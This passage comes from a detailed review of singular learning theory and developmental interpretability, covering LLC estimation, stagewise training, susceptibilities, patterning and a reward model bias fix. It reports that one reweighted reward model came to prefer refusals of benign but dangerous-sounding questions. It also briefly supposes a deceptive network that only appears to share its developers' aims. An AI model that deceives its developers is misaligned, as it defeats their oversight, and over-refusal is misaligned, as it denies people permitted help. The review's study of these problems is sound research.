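Vaintrob's strongest example is approximating a large table of parameters by the product of two thinner ones. The result depends on the table's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate patterns. To apply singular learning theory, one would treat the weak patterns as exactly zero and the strong ones as clearly nonzero. But in real networks most of the singular values decline smoothly, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) and α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the hundredth value is about 0.16 of the first and the thousandth about 0.06, with no gap between strong and weak patterns. Vaintrob reports that the theory's prediction then fails badly, even for how the free energy grows with the amount of data. Lau and colleagues' success with deep linear networks doesn't answer this objection, because the exact values of λ they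 used come from the theory's own limit.

Vaintrob nonetheless admires much of the experimental work. He interprets λ̂ as a heat capacity, a quantity from physics that is well defined whether or not there is a singularity nearby. On this view, researchers can still use λ̂ to measure how sensitive a solution is to disturbance, but the results don't confirm Watanabe's formula.

### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian learning?

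A Bayesian learner weighs every parameter setting at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. Researchers handle this difference by treating the neighbourhood of the trained parameters w* as a small Bayesian model, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the "local Bayesian model". This is enough to justify measuring the LLC of a trained network, since the shape of the loss landscape around w* doesn't depend on how training reached that point, but it doesn't justify predicting which solution training will find.

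Skalse did not count this gap against the theory because he thought experiments show that gradient descent gives results similar to Bayesian sampling. Murfet thought the gap was probably larger than Skalse believed. Another commenter agreed, pointing out that networks trained to add numbers on a clock face sometimes memorize the answers even when they could have learned the general rule. Skalse replied that a Bayesian sampler would also occasionally land on the memorizing solution. Deciding between them requires comparing how often gradient descent and Bayesian sampling produce that solution, and neither gave figures.

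In his 2025 plan, Wentworth called singular learning theory a probable foundation. One commenter on the plan objected that real learners search locally, and can find a complicated solution only if they can build it in pieces that each lower the loss.

Suppose a solution needs 60 effective parameters, and each one doubles the time a blind search takes. Finding them all at once takes about 2⁶⁰ steps, or a billion billion. If the solution consists of three pieces of 20 parameters each, and each piece is useful on its own, the search takes about three million steps. Some problems can't be divided up this way. For example, a network might have to report whether ten particular bits in a long string contain an odd number of ones, without being told which ten. Even if it has found nine of them, its guesses are no better than chance, so the loss provides almost no signal to guide learning.

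A Bayesian learner with enough data would find the answer anyway, because it considers every possibility. The commenter argued that gradient descent also depends on the paths between valleys. It can easily find a wide path by accident but not a narrow one, so a network might never reach a solution with a low λ if only narrow paths lead to it. The commenter had neither worked out the mathematics nor tested the idea.

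Several researchers have tried to connect gradient descent to Bayesian learning. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) mentions Khan and Rue's derivation of gradient descent as an approximate form of Bayesian learning. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) treats gradient descent as a kind of diffusion and uses the LLC to relate it to the posterior.

Larsson (2026) gives the most direct mathematical argument in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. He studies gradient descent with added random noise, in the limit of a small learning rate, for a network that has already reached zero loss. On the cross, such a network sits in one of the valleys. The noise keeps knocking it up the sides, and the gradient pushes it back down. Because the sides are steeper further from the centre, the gradient also pushes it slightly towards the centre. These pushes add up to a steady drift, which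 is ten times as strong at a distance of 0.1 from the centre as at a distance of 1. The network eventually reaches the centre and stays there.

If the loss is w₁⁴w₂² instead, the valley along w₂ = 0 has λ = 1/2 and the valley along w₁ = 0 has λ = 1/4. A network that starts in the first valley drifts to where the two cross, moves into the second and never returns. Larsson argues that the same should happen in general, with networks moving through increasingly singular regions. Bayesian learners also prefer more singular regions, but here the preference arises from local steps alone.

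However, the network can reach only regions connected to its starting point by a path of zero-loss parameters. The posterior favours the most singular solution wherever it is, so the two kinds of learning can still reach different solutions. This fits the commenter's claim that paths matter, although the commenter meant paths down into a valley of the loss landscape, while Larsson describes paths along the bottom of one.

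Larsson sets out other limits of the argument. He identifies the likely limiting behaviour but doesn't prove that the process converges to it. He assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction, whereas the noise in ordinary training depends on the data. His method requires a smoother loss function than many common networks have. He also studies what happens once the loss can fall no further, but most of the stages that developmental interpretability tries to explain occur while it is still falling.

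## What has developmental interpretability found in trained networks?

Larsson's argument covers networks whose loss has stopped falling. Finding out how structure forms before then requires watching networks train, which Hoogland and colleagues proposed in their July 2023 agenda. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions to organize interpretability around them. Researchers would then study a network one transition at a time, as developmental biologists explain an organism by following the embryo.

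They also conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. They admitted that the scientific status of these changes was unclear, because physicists don't speak of a phase transition in a single particle, and a single training run is more like one particle than like a gas. But the shape of the loss landscape influences both gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior, so they expected sudden changes in training to be related to phase transitions in the posterior.

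The agenda listed four ways it could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with a few large structures forming suddenly and almost everything else gradually. They might be too frequent, so that some part of the network is always in transition and researchers can't tell which changes matter. They might be too large, each involving most of the network, so researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network each time. Or the resulting structures might be too isolated from each other to add up to an understanding of the final model. Hoogland and colleagues had some evidence that transitions would not be too large, because networks can perform very well even when training can change them in only a few directions.

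In a comment on the agenda, Wentworth gave a stronger reason to care about transitions. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so observers can extrapolate its behaviour. This fails at a transition, which makes transitions what a safety researcher most needs to detect. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the agenda later, was less sure that it should centre on transitions. She thought singular learning theory might explain why networks generalize, whether or not they learn in transitions, and that explaining generalization was important enough to come first.

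By Wentworth's reasoning, predicting a transition before it happens would be the most valuable result. Finding a previously unknown structure and then confirming it by intervening on the network would also be valuable. Most results so far are more modest, because the methods recovered structures that researchers had already found by other means. A new method has to be able to recover known structures, but doing so doesn't show that the method is needed.

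### From a toy network to small transformers

The theory fits best in the smallest experiment, Chen and colleagues' study of a toy network with two hidden units. Training moves between critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and researchers can list these points and match each stage of training to one of them.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues moved on to two transformers in a 2024 paper, which they summarized in *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*. One had two layers of attention heads and about three million parameters, and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve small regression problems. They estimated the LLC at every saved checkpoint, plotted it over training, and treated the points where the curve was flat as boundaries between stages.

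The language model went through five stages. In the first it learned which words tend to follow each other, and in the second it learned longer phrases and began to use word position. In the third and fourth it built an induction circuit, which other researchers had described in 2022. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, this circuit predicts "Potter". A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Potter" is marked "Harry". When "Harry" reappears, a head in the second layer looks for a word with that mark and copies it. Two first-layer heads began marking words in the third stage, and two second-layer heads began looking for the marks in the fourth. In the fifth stage the model converged. Many of the boundaries between stages did not show up in the loss curve.

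Each input to the regression model contains several examples of a linear relationship, and the model has to predict the next value. At first its predictions shrank almost to zero, which is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples, because the slopes average out to zero across problems. Next it learned to use the examples. In the following two stages its LLC fell and parts of the network became simpler, while its performance stayed the same. For example, many of the weights that rescale its activations went to zero. Researchers could confirm this by looking at the weights directly, without using the LLC.

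These stages fit the theory less well than those of the toy network. A language model's loss does not pass through a series of plateaus, and its gradient never comes close to zero, so training doesn't move from one critical point to the next. The LLC is also defined at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained model hasn't reached. Hoogland and colleagues called their use of the LLC "a slight sleight of hand". They suggested that the model may be at a critical point for some subset of the data, but said that this needed more theoretical work.

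In the third stage, the language model's LLC fell while the model was building the first half of the induction circuit, a result they called "mysterious". This contradicts their simple reading of the curve, which is that a rising LLC is a sign that the model is building something and a falling LLC is a sign that it is simplifying.

They had also designed by hand the measurements they used to interpret each stage. With enough measurements, a researcher could probably find an interpretation for boundaries drawn almost anywhere, so a comparison with randomly placed boundaries would be useful. This is less of a concern for the induction circuit, because its two halves have a known order and the measurements for them already existed.

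Hoogland and colleagues also used a second method, which did not involve the loss landscape. They recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs throughout training and reduced these to a few dimensions that kept about 70 percent of the variation. The resulting path had sharp turning points. They warned that a random walk produces similar curves, so they kept only turning points that appeared at the same moment and place in several projections. The language model had two such points, one where it predicted that a space would follow a completed word and one where it used induction.

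They concluded that stages exist in more realistic models, counted this as validating a major prediction of singular learning theory, and wrote "We now think this is actually going to work." The experiments support the existence of stages, but they provide less support for the claim that these are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, since the researchers acknowledged that the theory's account of critical points doesn't describe how these models train.

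The program has also tested a prediction about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves a version of Watanabe's free energy formula for an idealized learner that weights each policy by exp(−nG), where G is the policy's estimated regret after n attempts. This implies that the learner should start with simple, high-regret policies and move to more complex ones with lower regret.

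To see whether ordinary training does the same, the experimenters trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose.

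This prediction could have failed, so the experiment is a better test than interpreting the stages afterwards. It is still a lenient test, because the idea that learners master simple behaviour before complex behaviour is much older than the application of this theory to neural networks. The middle stage is the most interesting for safety, because someone who tested the agent only with the cheese in the corner could not have told whether it was going to the corner or to the cheese.

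### Locating a change in one component

The LLC of a whole network can show when something changed but not where. In 2025 Wang, Hoogland and colleagues introduced a refined version that applies to one component at a time, such as an attention head. The sampler moves only that component's parameters and holds the rest of the network fixed. The refined estimates distinguished the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms were already known.

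Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, asked a more specific question, which is how a component would respond to a small change in the training data, such as a little more computer code or legal text. They call this response a susceptibility. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, write the susceptibility of component C to a token y (a word or part of one) in context x as

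χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)].

Here w is a parameter setting sampled near the trained one, φ_C is some number measured on the component, ℓ is the loss on that token in that context, and L is the average loss on all the data.

The formula follows from the way a Bayesian learner weighs parameters. Suppose copies of the chosen token in its context replace a small fraction ε of the data. The average loss changes from L to L + ε(ℓ − L). The learner's weight on each parameter setting w was proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), so the change multiplies it by exp(−nβε(ℓ(w) − L(w))). Settings with high loss on the chosen token lose weight, which for small ε shifts the average of φ_C by −εnβ times the covariance of φ_C and ℓ − L. Researchers can therefore predict the effect of a small change in the data without retraining the network.

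For example, suppose φ_C measures how badly the sampler has disrupted an induction head, and equals 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four draws. For the second "Potter" in a text, which the model predicts by induction, ℓ − L might be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The covariance is 0.25, so the susceptibility is −0.25. The negative sign means more data of this kind would shift the learner towards settings in which the head is less disrupted. The susceptibility would be zero for a token that depends on the head exactly as much as the average token does, because ℓ − L would not vary with φ_C, and positive for a token that depends on the head less than average.

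Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the attention heads of a three-million-parameter transformer. *Structural Inference* reports that the heads responded differently to different kinds of data, and that these differences separated the induction circuit from the multigram circuit, which handles common phrases, and distinguished types of induction head. The method arranges the responses in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, then breaks the table into its strongest patterns. One pattern connected induction in the text to the heads that carry it out. Other researchers had already identified both circuits, so this result again recovers known structure, though the team did not specify in advance what the method should look for.

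Gordon and colleagues looked for structure in Pythia-14M without specifying it in advance. The model has 14 million parameters and belongs to a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They calculated the responses of its attention heads to 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text, and linked each token to the tokens with the most similar responses. A good cluster of tokens has few links to the outside, and so a low conductance, which is the share of its members' link ends that belong to links leaving the cluster. If 50 of 1,000 link ends belong to such links, the conductance is 0.05.

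They found 510 clusters that a person could interpret. One contains words that open a sentence, such as "Finally" and "Thus", and another contains commas in lists of email addresses. Seven of the twelve examples in one table consist of a single token, but the method does more than sort tokens by spelling, because it also separates different uses of the same token. A full stop in a decimal number falls into a different cluster from one at the end of a statement, and an asterisk that means multiplication is separate from one that marks emphasis.

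Gordon and colleagues propose that tokens have similar susceptibilities when they follow their contexts for similar reasons. Suppose that after some sentences a capitalized word follows 80 percent of the time and a new line 20 percent, while after others the percentages are reversed. Singular value decomposition splits this two-by-two table into an average pattern of strength 1 and a contrast pattern of strength 0.6. A network that had learned only the average would respond to both kinds of sentence alike. Once it learns the contrast, the susceptibilities for the two kinds can separate. Nobody knows the full table of probabilities for real text, so their claim that each cluster reflects a strong pattern of this kind remains a hypothesis.

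Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, a model five times the size. The clusters also stayed coherent in larger models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that they reflect regularities in text rather than quirks of one small network. The agreement with sparse autoencoders makes both methods more credible but doesn't show that susceptibilities are the better tool.

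### Billions of parameters

In its first progress report, Timaeus said it was unsure whether researchers could estimate the theory's quantities at sufficient scale and whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic models. By the end of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had applied its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". However, nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so running an estimator on one does not show that the estimate is right.

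In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for an independent check. If a network needs only a small part of its capacity for its task, it should be possible to compress it heavily before the loss rises by some fixed amount. They had the most success studying quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits.

They also proved that the LLC is directly connected to compression. A sender can transmit a dataset by first sending a trained network and then using its predictions to encode the data. The sender can save space by specifying the network only roughly. If the parameter settings within the permitted error fill 1/1,024 of parameter space, ten bits are enough to pick out that region. With n examples, the best permitted error is proportional to 1/n, so the length of the network's description grows as λ log n, the complexity penalty in Watanabe's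 formula.

In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC were generally harder to compress. For quantization, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. The agreement is reassuring because the estimator and the compression algorithm have little in common. But any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated across checkpoints, so the result would be more convincing if it also held between models at the same stage. Developers who want to know how far they can compress a model can simply compress it, so they have little reason to estimate the LLC first.

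### A test against a known circuit

None of this shows whether the geometry of the loss landscape identifies the components that perform a particular computation in a large model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They reasoned that removing an important component should change the network's predictions a lot, and that disturbing its parameters should raise the loss quickly.

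The researchers first needed a circuit that someone had identified without using the geometry, and they chose bracket matching. In the string "( [ ] (", the next closing bracket must be round to match the most recent bracket still open. A simple program can solve the task with a stack, a list of open brackets that grows when one opens and shrinks when one closes. Researchers therefore know exactly what a network should track at each point.

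The model was Pythia-1B, which has 144 components in 16 layers. Each layer has eight attention heads and one MLP, a block that processes each position separately. With four types of bracket, the fully trained model predicted the right closing bracket about 60 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it mostly predicted an opening bracket, which was usually also legal at that point.

Ji and colleagues traced the skill to 26 components by switching components off and restoring them. These 26 encode each bracket, update the stack, read off which type of bracket is due, translate this into a closing bracket, and shape the final prediction. To check this account, they erased the stack information from the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61 to 15 percent, but stayed between 58 and 63 percent when they erased random information of the same size.

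They then measured the geometry around every component at all 154 released checkpoints. Their main measure was Fisher information, which describes how sharply the network's predictions change as the parameters move in each direction. The sum of this curvature over all directions is the Fisher trace. For each component, they correlated changes in the Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next with changes in the effect of removing that component. They first ranked both sets of changes to limit the influence of extreme values, and removed the part that was predictable from changes in the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 percent of them.

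Most of that correlation comes from a trend that the whole model shares, which weakens its support for the theory. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher trace with the median removal effect across all components, the correlation was 0.50. The original correlation is therefore weak evidence about what makes one component different from another.

The Fisher trace carried some information about individual components. The correlation fell to 0.26 when Ji and colleagues paired each component with another chosen at random, and in 82 percent of cases a component's Fisher trace fitted its own removal effect better than it fitted other components' effects. But the correlation was only slightly higher for the circuit's 26 components (0.56) than for the other 118 (0.49). The Fisher trace is also not very local. Ji and colleagues attributed only about a fifth of the change in a component's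 trace to its own weights, and the rest to earlier and later parts of the network.

They next asked whether the LLC adds anything to ordinary curvature. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, each direction adds at most ½ to the estimate, and less if its curvature is small compared with the pull of the tether. This comparison depends on the product τr², where τ controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss and r controls how far it can move. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 4 and another has 400. When τr² is 0.0001, the steeper direction contributes almost a hundred times as much, so the estimate mostly reflects total curvature. When τr² is 100, both contribute almost exactly ½, so the estimate reflects the number of directions with appreciable curvature. In both cases, one can calculate the estimate from the curvature alone, and it equals half of what David MacKay described in 1992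 as the effective number of well-determined parameters.

Singular learning theory's distinctive contribution should appear where the loss is not shaped like a quadratic bowl, for example where it rises as the fourth power of the distance. Ji and colleagues found almost no such contribution when they kept the parameters close enough to preserve the model's predictions. At τr² = 10,000, the correction beyond curvature was typically about 0.03 percent of the estimate.

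The count of directions didn't settle on a definite value either. As the setting τr² rose from 10,000 to a million, the count grew roughly as (τr²)^0.6, or about fifteenfold. This is what one would expect from Vaintrob's objection. There was no gap between directions that matter and directions that don't, so the count depended on the cutoff the researchers chose.

A count can also fail to reflect how important a component is. Suppose a component's output is sθ, training has set θ to 1, and predictions follow a bell curve of variance one around that output. Moving θ changes the predictions by ½s²(θ − 1)², so the component has an LLC of ½ whatever the value of s. Removing the component changes the predictions by ½s², which is 0.005 if s is 0.1 and 50 if s is 10. The LLC doesn't reflect this 10,000-fold difference. Something similar seems to have happened in the bracket circuit. The median correlation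 between changes in the count and changes in the effect of removal was 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. As the circuit developed, its components mostly became stronger in directions they already used.

A simpler measure did much better. Ji and colleagues calculated how sharply a small increase or decrease in a component's output changes the predictions. Changes in this measure correlated at 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component, and once they accounted for it, the Fisher trace added almost nothing. This is unsurprising because removing a component amounts to turning its output all the way down. Still, researchers could use this measure to find which components are becoming important without any singular learning theory.

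The geometry of single components also missed redundancy. The eight attention heads in the first layer can compensate for each other, so removing all of them does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). Measuring components in pairs helped a little. For pairs connected with the circuit, a measure of how one component changes the network's response to the other had a correlation of about 0.15 with their joint effect, compared with 0.05 for other pairs. This link goes beyond ordinary curvature, but it is weak.

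### Where the standard sampler goes

Ji and colleagues' most troubling finding concerns the estimator of the *local* learning coefficient, whose sampler has to stay near the trained parameters. With standard settings in Pythia-1B, the sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, enough to change the model's predictions. When they constrained the sampler tightly enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the constraint and contained no usable information about the loss. They got around this by fixing a region in which the predictions hold and discarding every sample outside it.

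The wandering sampler's estimate rose and fell with the fourth-power part of the loss, and its correlation with the Fisher trace was close to zero after controlling for that part. The fourth-power part followed nearly the same course in every component, so an auditor can't use it to identify which component performs the computation. Unlike the strictly local measures, the estimate also tracked the model's progress in learning to represent the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46.

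This makes the earlier results on billion-parameter models harder to interpret but does not refute them. The correlation Urdshals and colleagues found between the estimate and compressibility could still hold, since quantization also moves every parameter at once and a sampler that wanders may measure robustness to that kind of disturbance. Vaintrob's reading of the estimate as a measure of sensitivity would also hold. But the estimate may not be the LLC of Watanabe's theory, in which case theorems about the LLC would not necessarily apply to it.

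Ji and colleagues say their work establishes a correspondence between the two fields, and it partly does. At the final checkpoint, ranking the 144 components by an LLC estimate gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text that contains brackets, although they had not identified the circuit for such text. They studied one model and one artificial task, and another skill might show a closer match.

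### Discovery and advance warning

Finding something new has been harder than recovering the induction circuit. The simplification in the regression model is a reasonable candidate for a new discovery, since it coincided with changes in the LLC and inspecting the weights confirmed it. The clusters in Pythia-14M with no matching autoencoder feature may contain others. But a cluster is a pattern in measured responses, and to show that a mechanism lies behind it, a researcher would have to intervene, as Ji and colleagues did when they erased the stack. Changing the training data to produce a predicted structure, as *Patterning* aims to do, would be even stronger evidence.

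The bracket circuit also bears on the first worry raised in the agenda, that transitions might be too infrequent. Pythia-1B gradually learned to match brackets but never fully mastered it. This is only one, artificial skill, but it shows that a network can develop an identifiable circuit without an obvious transition. The induction circuit did form in distinct stages, but it was one of the examples that inspired the agenda, so it was likely to fit the agenda. To find out which case is typical, researchers would need to sample circuits without knowing in advance how they formed.

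The experiments on stages are not forecasts either. Researchers located the stages of the small transformers from flat points in the LLC curve, and a flat point in a noisy curve is recognizable only after seeing what comes next. In the cheese experiment, researchers predicted the order in which policies would appear but not when the agent would switch.

A commenter on the 2023 agenda asked whether researchers could look at a network and see what it was about to learn. Murfet replied that performance lags behind a transition, and that in the toy network the learning coefficient seemed to show a transition was under way before performance changed. He didn't know whether the signal came early enough to catch a structure as it started to form. He guessed that the transition would contain the information needed to understand the new structure, so researchers would not have to trace its formation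 step by step. If he is right, that would help researchers explain a dangerous ability after it appears, but not stop training before it does.

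## Have the results been used to make AI systems safer?

The researchers behind developmental interpretability have proposed a way to prevent a dangerous ability from forming, which would be better than explaining it afterwards. Susceptibilities predict how part of a network will respond to a change in the training data. In *Patterning*, published in January 2026, George Wang and Daniel Murfet used them in reverse, starting from the response they wanted and calculating which change in the data should produce it.

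### Choosing data to produce a structure

They first train a network in the ordinary way and choose some quantities to control, such as how much the loss rises when the sampler disturbs a particular attention head. They estimate how each quantity responds to each piece of training data and put the results in a table, χ, with a row for each quantity and a column for each piece of data. If dh is a small change in the weights given to the data, the quantities change, apart from a constant factor, by

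dμ = χ dh.

To find the data that should produce a wanted change dμ, they calculate

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. It picks the smallest change in the data that gives the wanted result. They then train a new network on the reweighted data.

For example, suppose adding one unit of computer code raises some quantity by 3 and adding one unit of legal text raises it by 1. A researcher who wants to raise it by 1 could add a third of a unit of code or a whole unit of legal text. The pseudo-inverse gives 0.3 units of code and 0.1 of legal text, which together raise the quantity by 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and have the smallest sum of squares of any combination that does so.

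Wang and Murfet retrained the three-million-parameter language model in which earlier work had found the induction circuit. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most closely tied to that circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four networks at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier than usual, and the networks trained with 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. In the runs Wang and Murfet compared, every reweighted network predicted the original text worse than the ordinary one did.

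The prediction was correct but not very risky, since a network seldom learns a skill when its training ignores the examples that require it. A researcher could also have found many of the same tokens by searching for repeated pairs of words. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the network. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall in larger models, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of a model's size, while the computation needed for a fixed set of measurements grows only in proportion to size.

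In their second experiment, they trained small transformers to judge whether a string of up to 40 round brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each kind. Testing on the excluded strings showed which rule the networks had learned. Average accuracy across 100 networks was 31 percent, because most had learned to count.

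When two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of the nesting solution. When Wang and Murfet replaced over a third of the incorrect strings with these, all 100 new networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the excluded strings fell to 0.4 percent. Both rules reject the added strings, so their labels did not favour counting.

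Steering networks towards the intended rule worked less well. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average accuracy only to 50 percent. The strings did this by lowering the LLC of both solutions, nesting more than counting, although they were meant to raise the LLC of counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes small changes.

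An engineer who knew about the two rules could have added some of the excluded strings with the right labels. Patterning would be more valuable where nobody can write such examples, as might happen with a deceptive network, one that only appears to share its developers' aims. But Wang and Murfet chose their strings by comparing networks that they had already sorted by accuracy on the excluded strings. To use the same procedure against deception, researchers would first need a way to tell a deceptive network from an honest one.

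### Tracing behaviour back to data

Developers may also want to know which training examples are responsible for something a network does. The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how giving more weight to training example i would change some quantity φ, such as the loss on a test question. The classical formula is

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the example and H is the table of curvatures of the training loss. In a singular model, H has no inverse, because in some directions the loss has no curvature. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the formula with −Cov[ℓᵢ, φ], calculated over parameter settings sampled near the trained ones.

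An example with one parameter shows how the classical and Bayesian influences are related. Suppose moving the parameter by x changes φ by ax and ℓᵢ by bx, and raises the total training loss by ½hx². The classical influence is −ab/h. If the sampler's tether has strength γ, x has variance 1/(h + γ), so the Bayesian influence is −ab/(h + γ), which stays finite even when h is zero. Engineers already get the same result by adding γ to the curvatures in the classical formula, so the new method is worth using only if it takes less compute or handles losses that aren't bowl-shaped.

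Kreer and colleagues retrained small image classifiers on many random subsets of the training data and checked how well each method had predicted the losses. Their own method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical formula, and both did better than two other methods. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, EK-FAC was more accurate. They attributed their method's lower accuracy there to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

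EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifiers, which had around two million parameters. On the largest Pythia models, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster at measuring how 400 pieces of text influenced 18 queries. That gap would shrink with more queries, because much of EK-FAC's computation is done once, at the start. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so Kreer and colleagues compared only the methods' computing requirements at that scale, and did not use retraining to check their accuracy. In their one retraining test on a language model, EK-FAC did better.

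### Correcting a reward model

The most practical test so far came in September 2026. Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from pairs in which one answer was preferred to the other. Reward models tend to overrate long and heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used patterning to reduce this bias in a nine-billion-parameter reward model built from Google's Gemma 2 and trained on 74,508 pairs of answers.

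Wang and colleagues measured the bias with RM-Bench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. In the Easy part the better answer is also longer or more formatted, in the Normal part the styles match, and in the Hard part the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The ordinary model scored 87.6 percent on Easy and 42.4 percent on Hard, which is worse than chance. The researchers then calculated weights for the training pairs that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on the other two parts, and trained again with those weights. The Hard score rose to 56.6 percent.

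They also tried a finer version with separate targets for Easy, Normal and Hard in each of five subject areas. The table gives the changes in percentage points. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models. SteerRM, the closest competing method, suppresses features linked to formatting while the model runs.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
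| Patterning, 3 targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Patterning, 15 targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 | not reported |

The finer version of patterning and SteerRM had almost the same effect on RM-Bench, although the comparison is loose because SteerRM's figures come from a different model. When SteerRM's developers used RM-Bench itself to choose which features to suppress, as patterning uses it to choose weights, their best gain on Hard was 13.2 points. SteerRM needs no retraining, whereas patterning took a full training run for each set of targets, plus about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips to measure the susceptibilities. Patterning clearly beat a simpler method that reweighted the pairs by length alone. The simpler method overcorrected so much that the model did better on Hard than on Easy, and it lost much more on RewardBench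 2 than patterning did.

The version with three targets had the side effect of making the model far more likely to prefer a refusal when a question sounds dangerous but a chatbot should answer it. On RM-Bench's Easy comparisons for such questions, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the problem came from 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When they reset these weights to 1 and trained again, the loss of accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

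This is a good example of what a developer might want from the method, since each weight belongs to a training pair that a person can read. Retraining the model could have disproved the explanation, but it mostly held. Still, an engineer who knew that the method penalized long answers might have suspected these pairs without looking at the weights.

Wang and colleagues also used the weights to train a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, without measuring any new susceptibilities, and it gained 13.6 points on Hard. A developer could therefore calculate weights on a small model and use them on a larger one from the same family. The gain was only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, while SteerRM gained 9.2 on a reward model built from that model.

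All these gains are less certain than they look, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the improvement. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither test was fully independent. They evaluated only the reward model and did not train a chatbot on its scores to see whether the chatbot's answers improved.

The results provide little support for singular learning theory itself. The formula assumes small changes to the data, but the typical pair's weight changed by more than half its original value. About 5 percent of the weights became negative, and for those pairs Wang and colleagues swapped which answer counted as better. They say that the method's success with such large changes is an empirical finding that does not follow from the theory, and concede that theorists do not fully understand what their sampler measures.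 Ji and colleagues later found that the standard sampler moved far from the trained parameters in a model with one billion parameters. If it did the same here, the weights may be useful for reasons largely unrelated to the local geometry of the loss.

A study like this can't show whether AI companies use the method. The system cards that companies publish with new models describe only part of their safety work, and some of the rest is private. Wang and colleagues report that the industry still addresses this kind of bias mainly by collecting and curating more data. One group they cite selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million and used them to train some of the reward models most resistant to the bias.

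### An image editor and an imagined audit

Wentworth and Lorell tried to put natural latents to practical use in late 2023 and early 2024. They wanted to build an image editor that would find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, users should be able to change a recognizable part of a picture directly. Wentworth and Lorell would then learn from users' reactions where the theory was wrong.

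To save time, they tried the easiest option at every step. They expected to learn something even if the editor failed. After three or four months, the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little about why. Wentworth later judged the project a serious mistake.

He also clarified that the earlier experiment, which he had said worked "quite well", used a small network trained on handwritten digits. The new results were about as good, but he now wanted to move one person's head, whereas he had previously counted any natural-looking movement in the picture as success. The failure is weak evidence against the theory, since a hurried attempt can fail for many reasons, but it leaves the theory without a demonstrated use.

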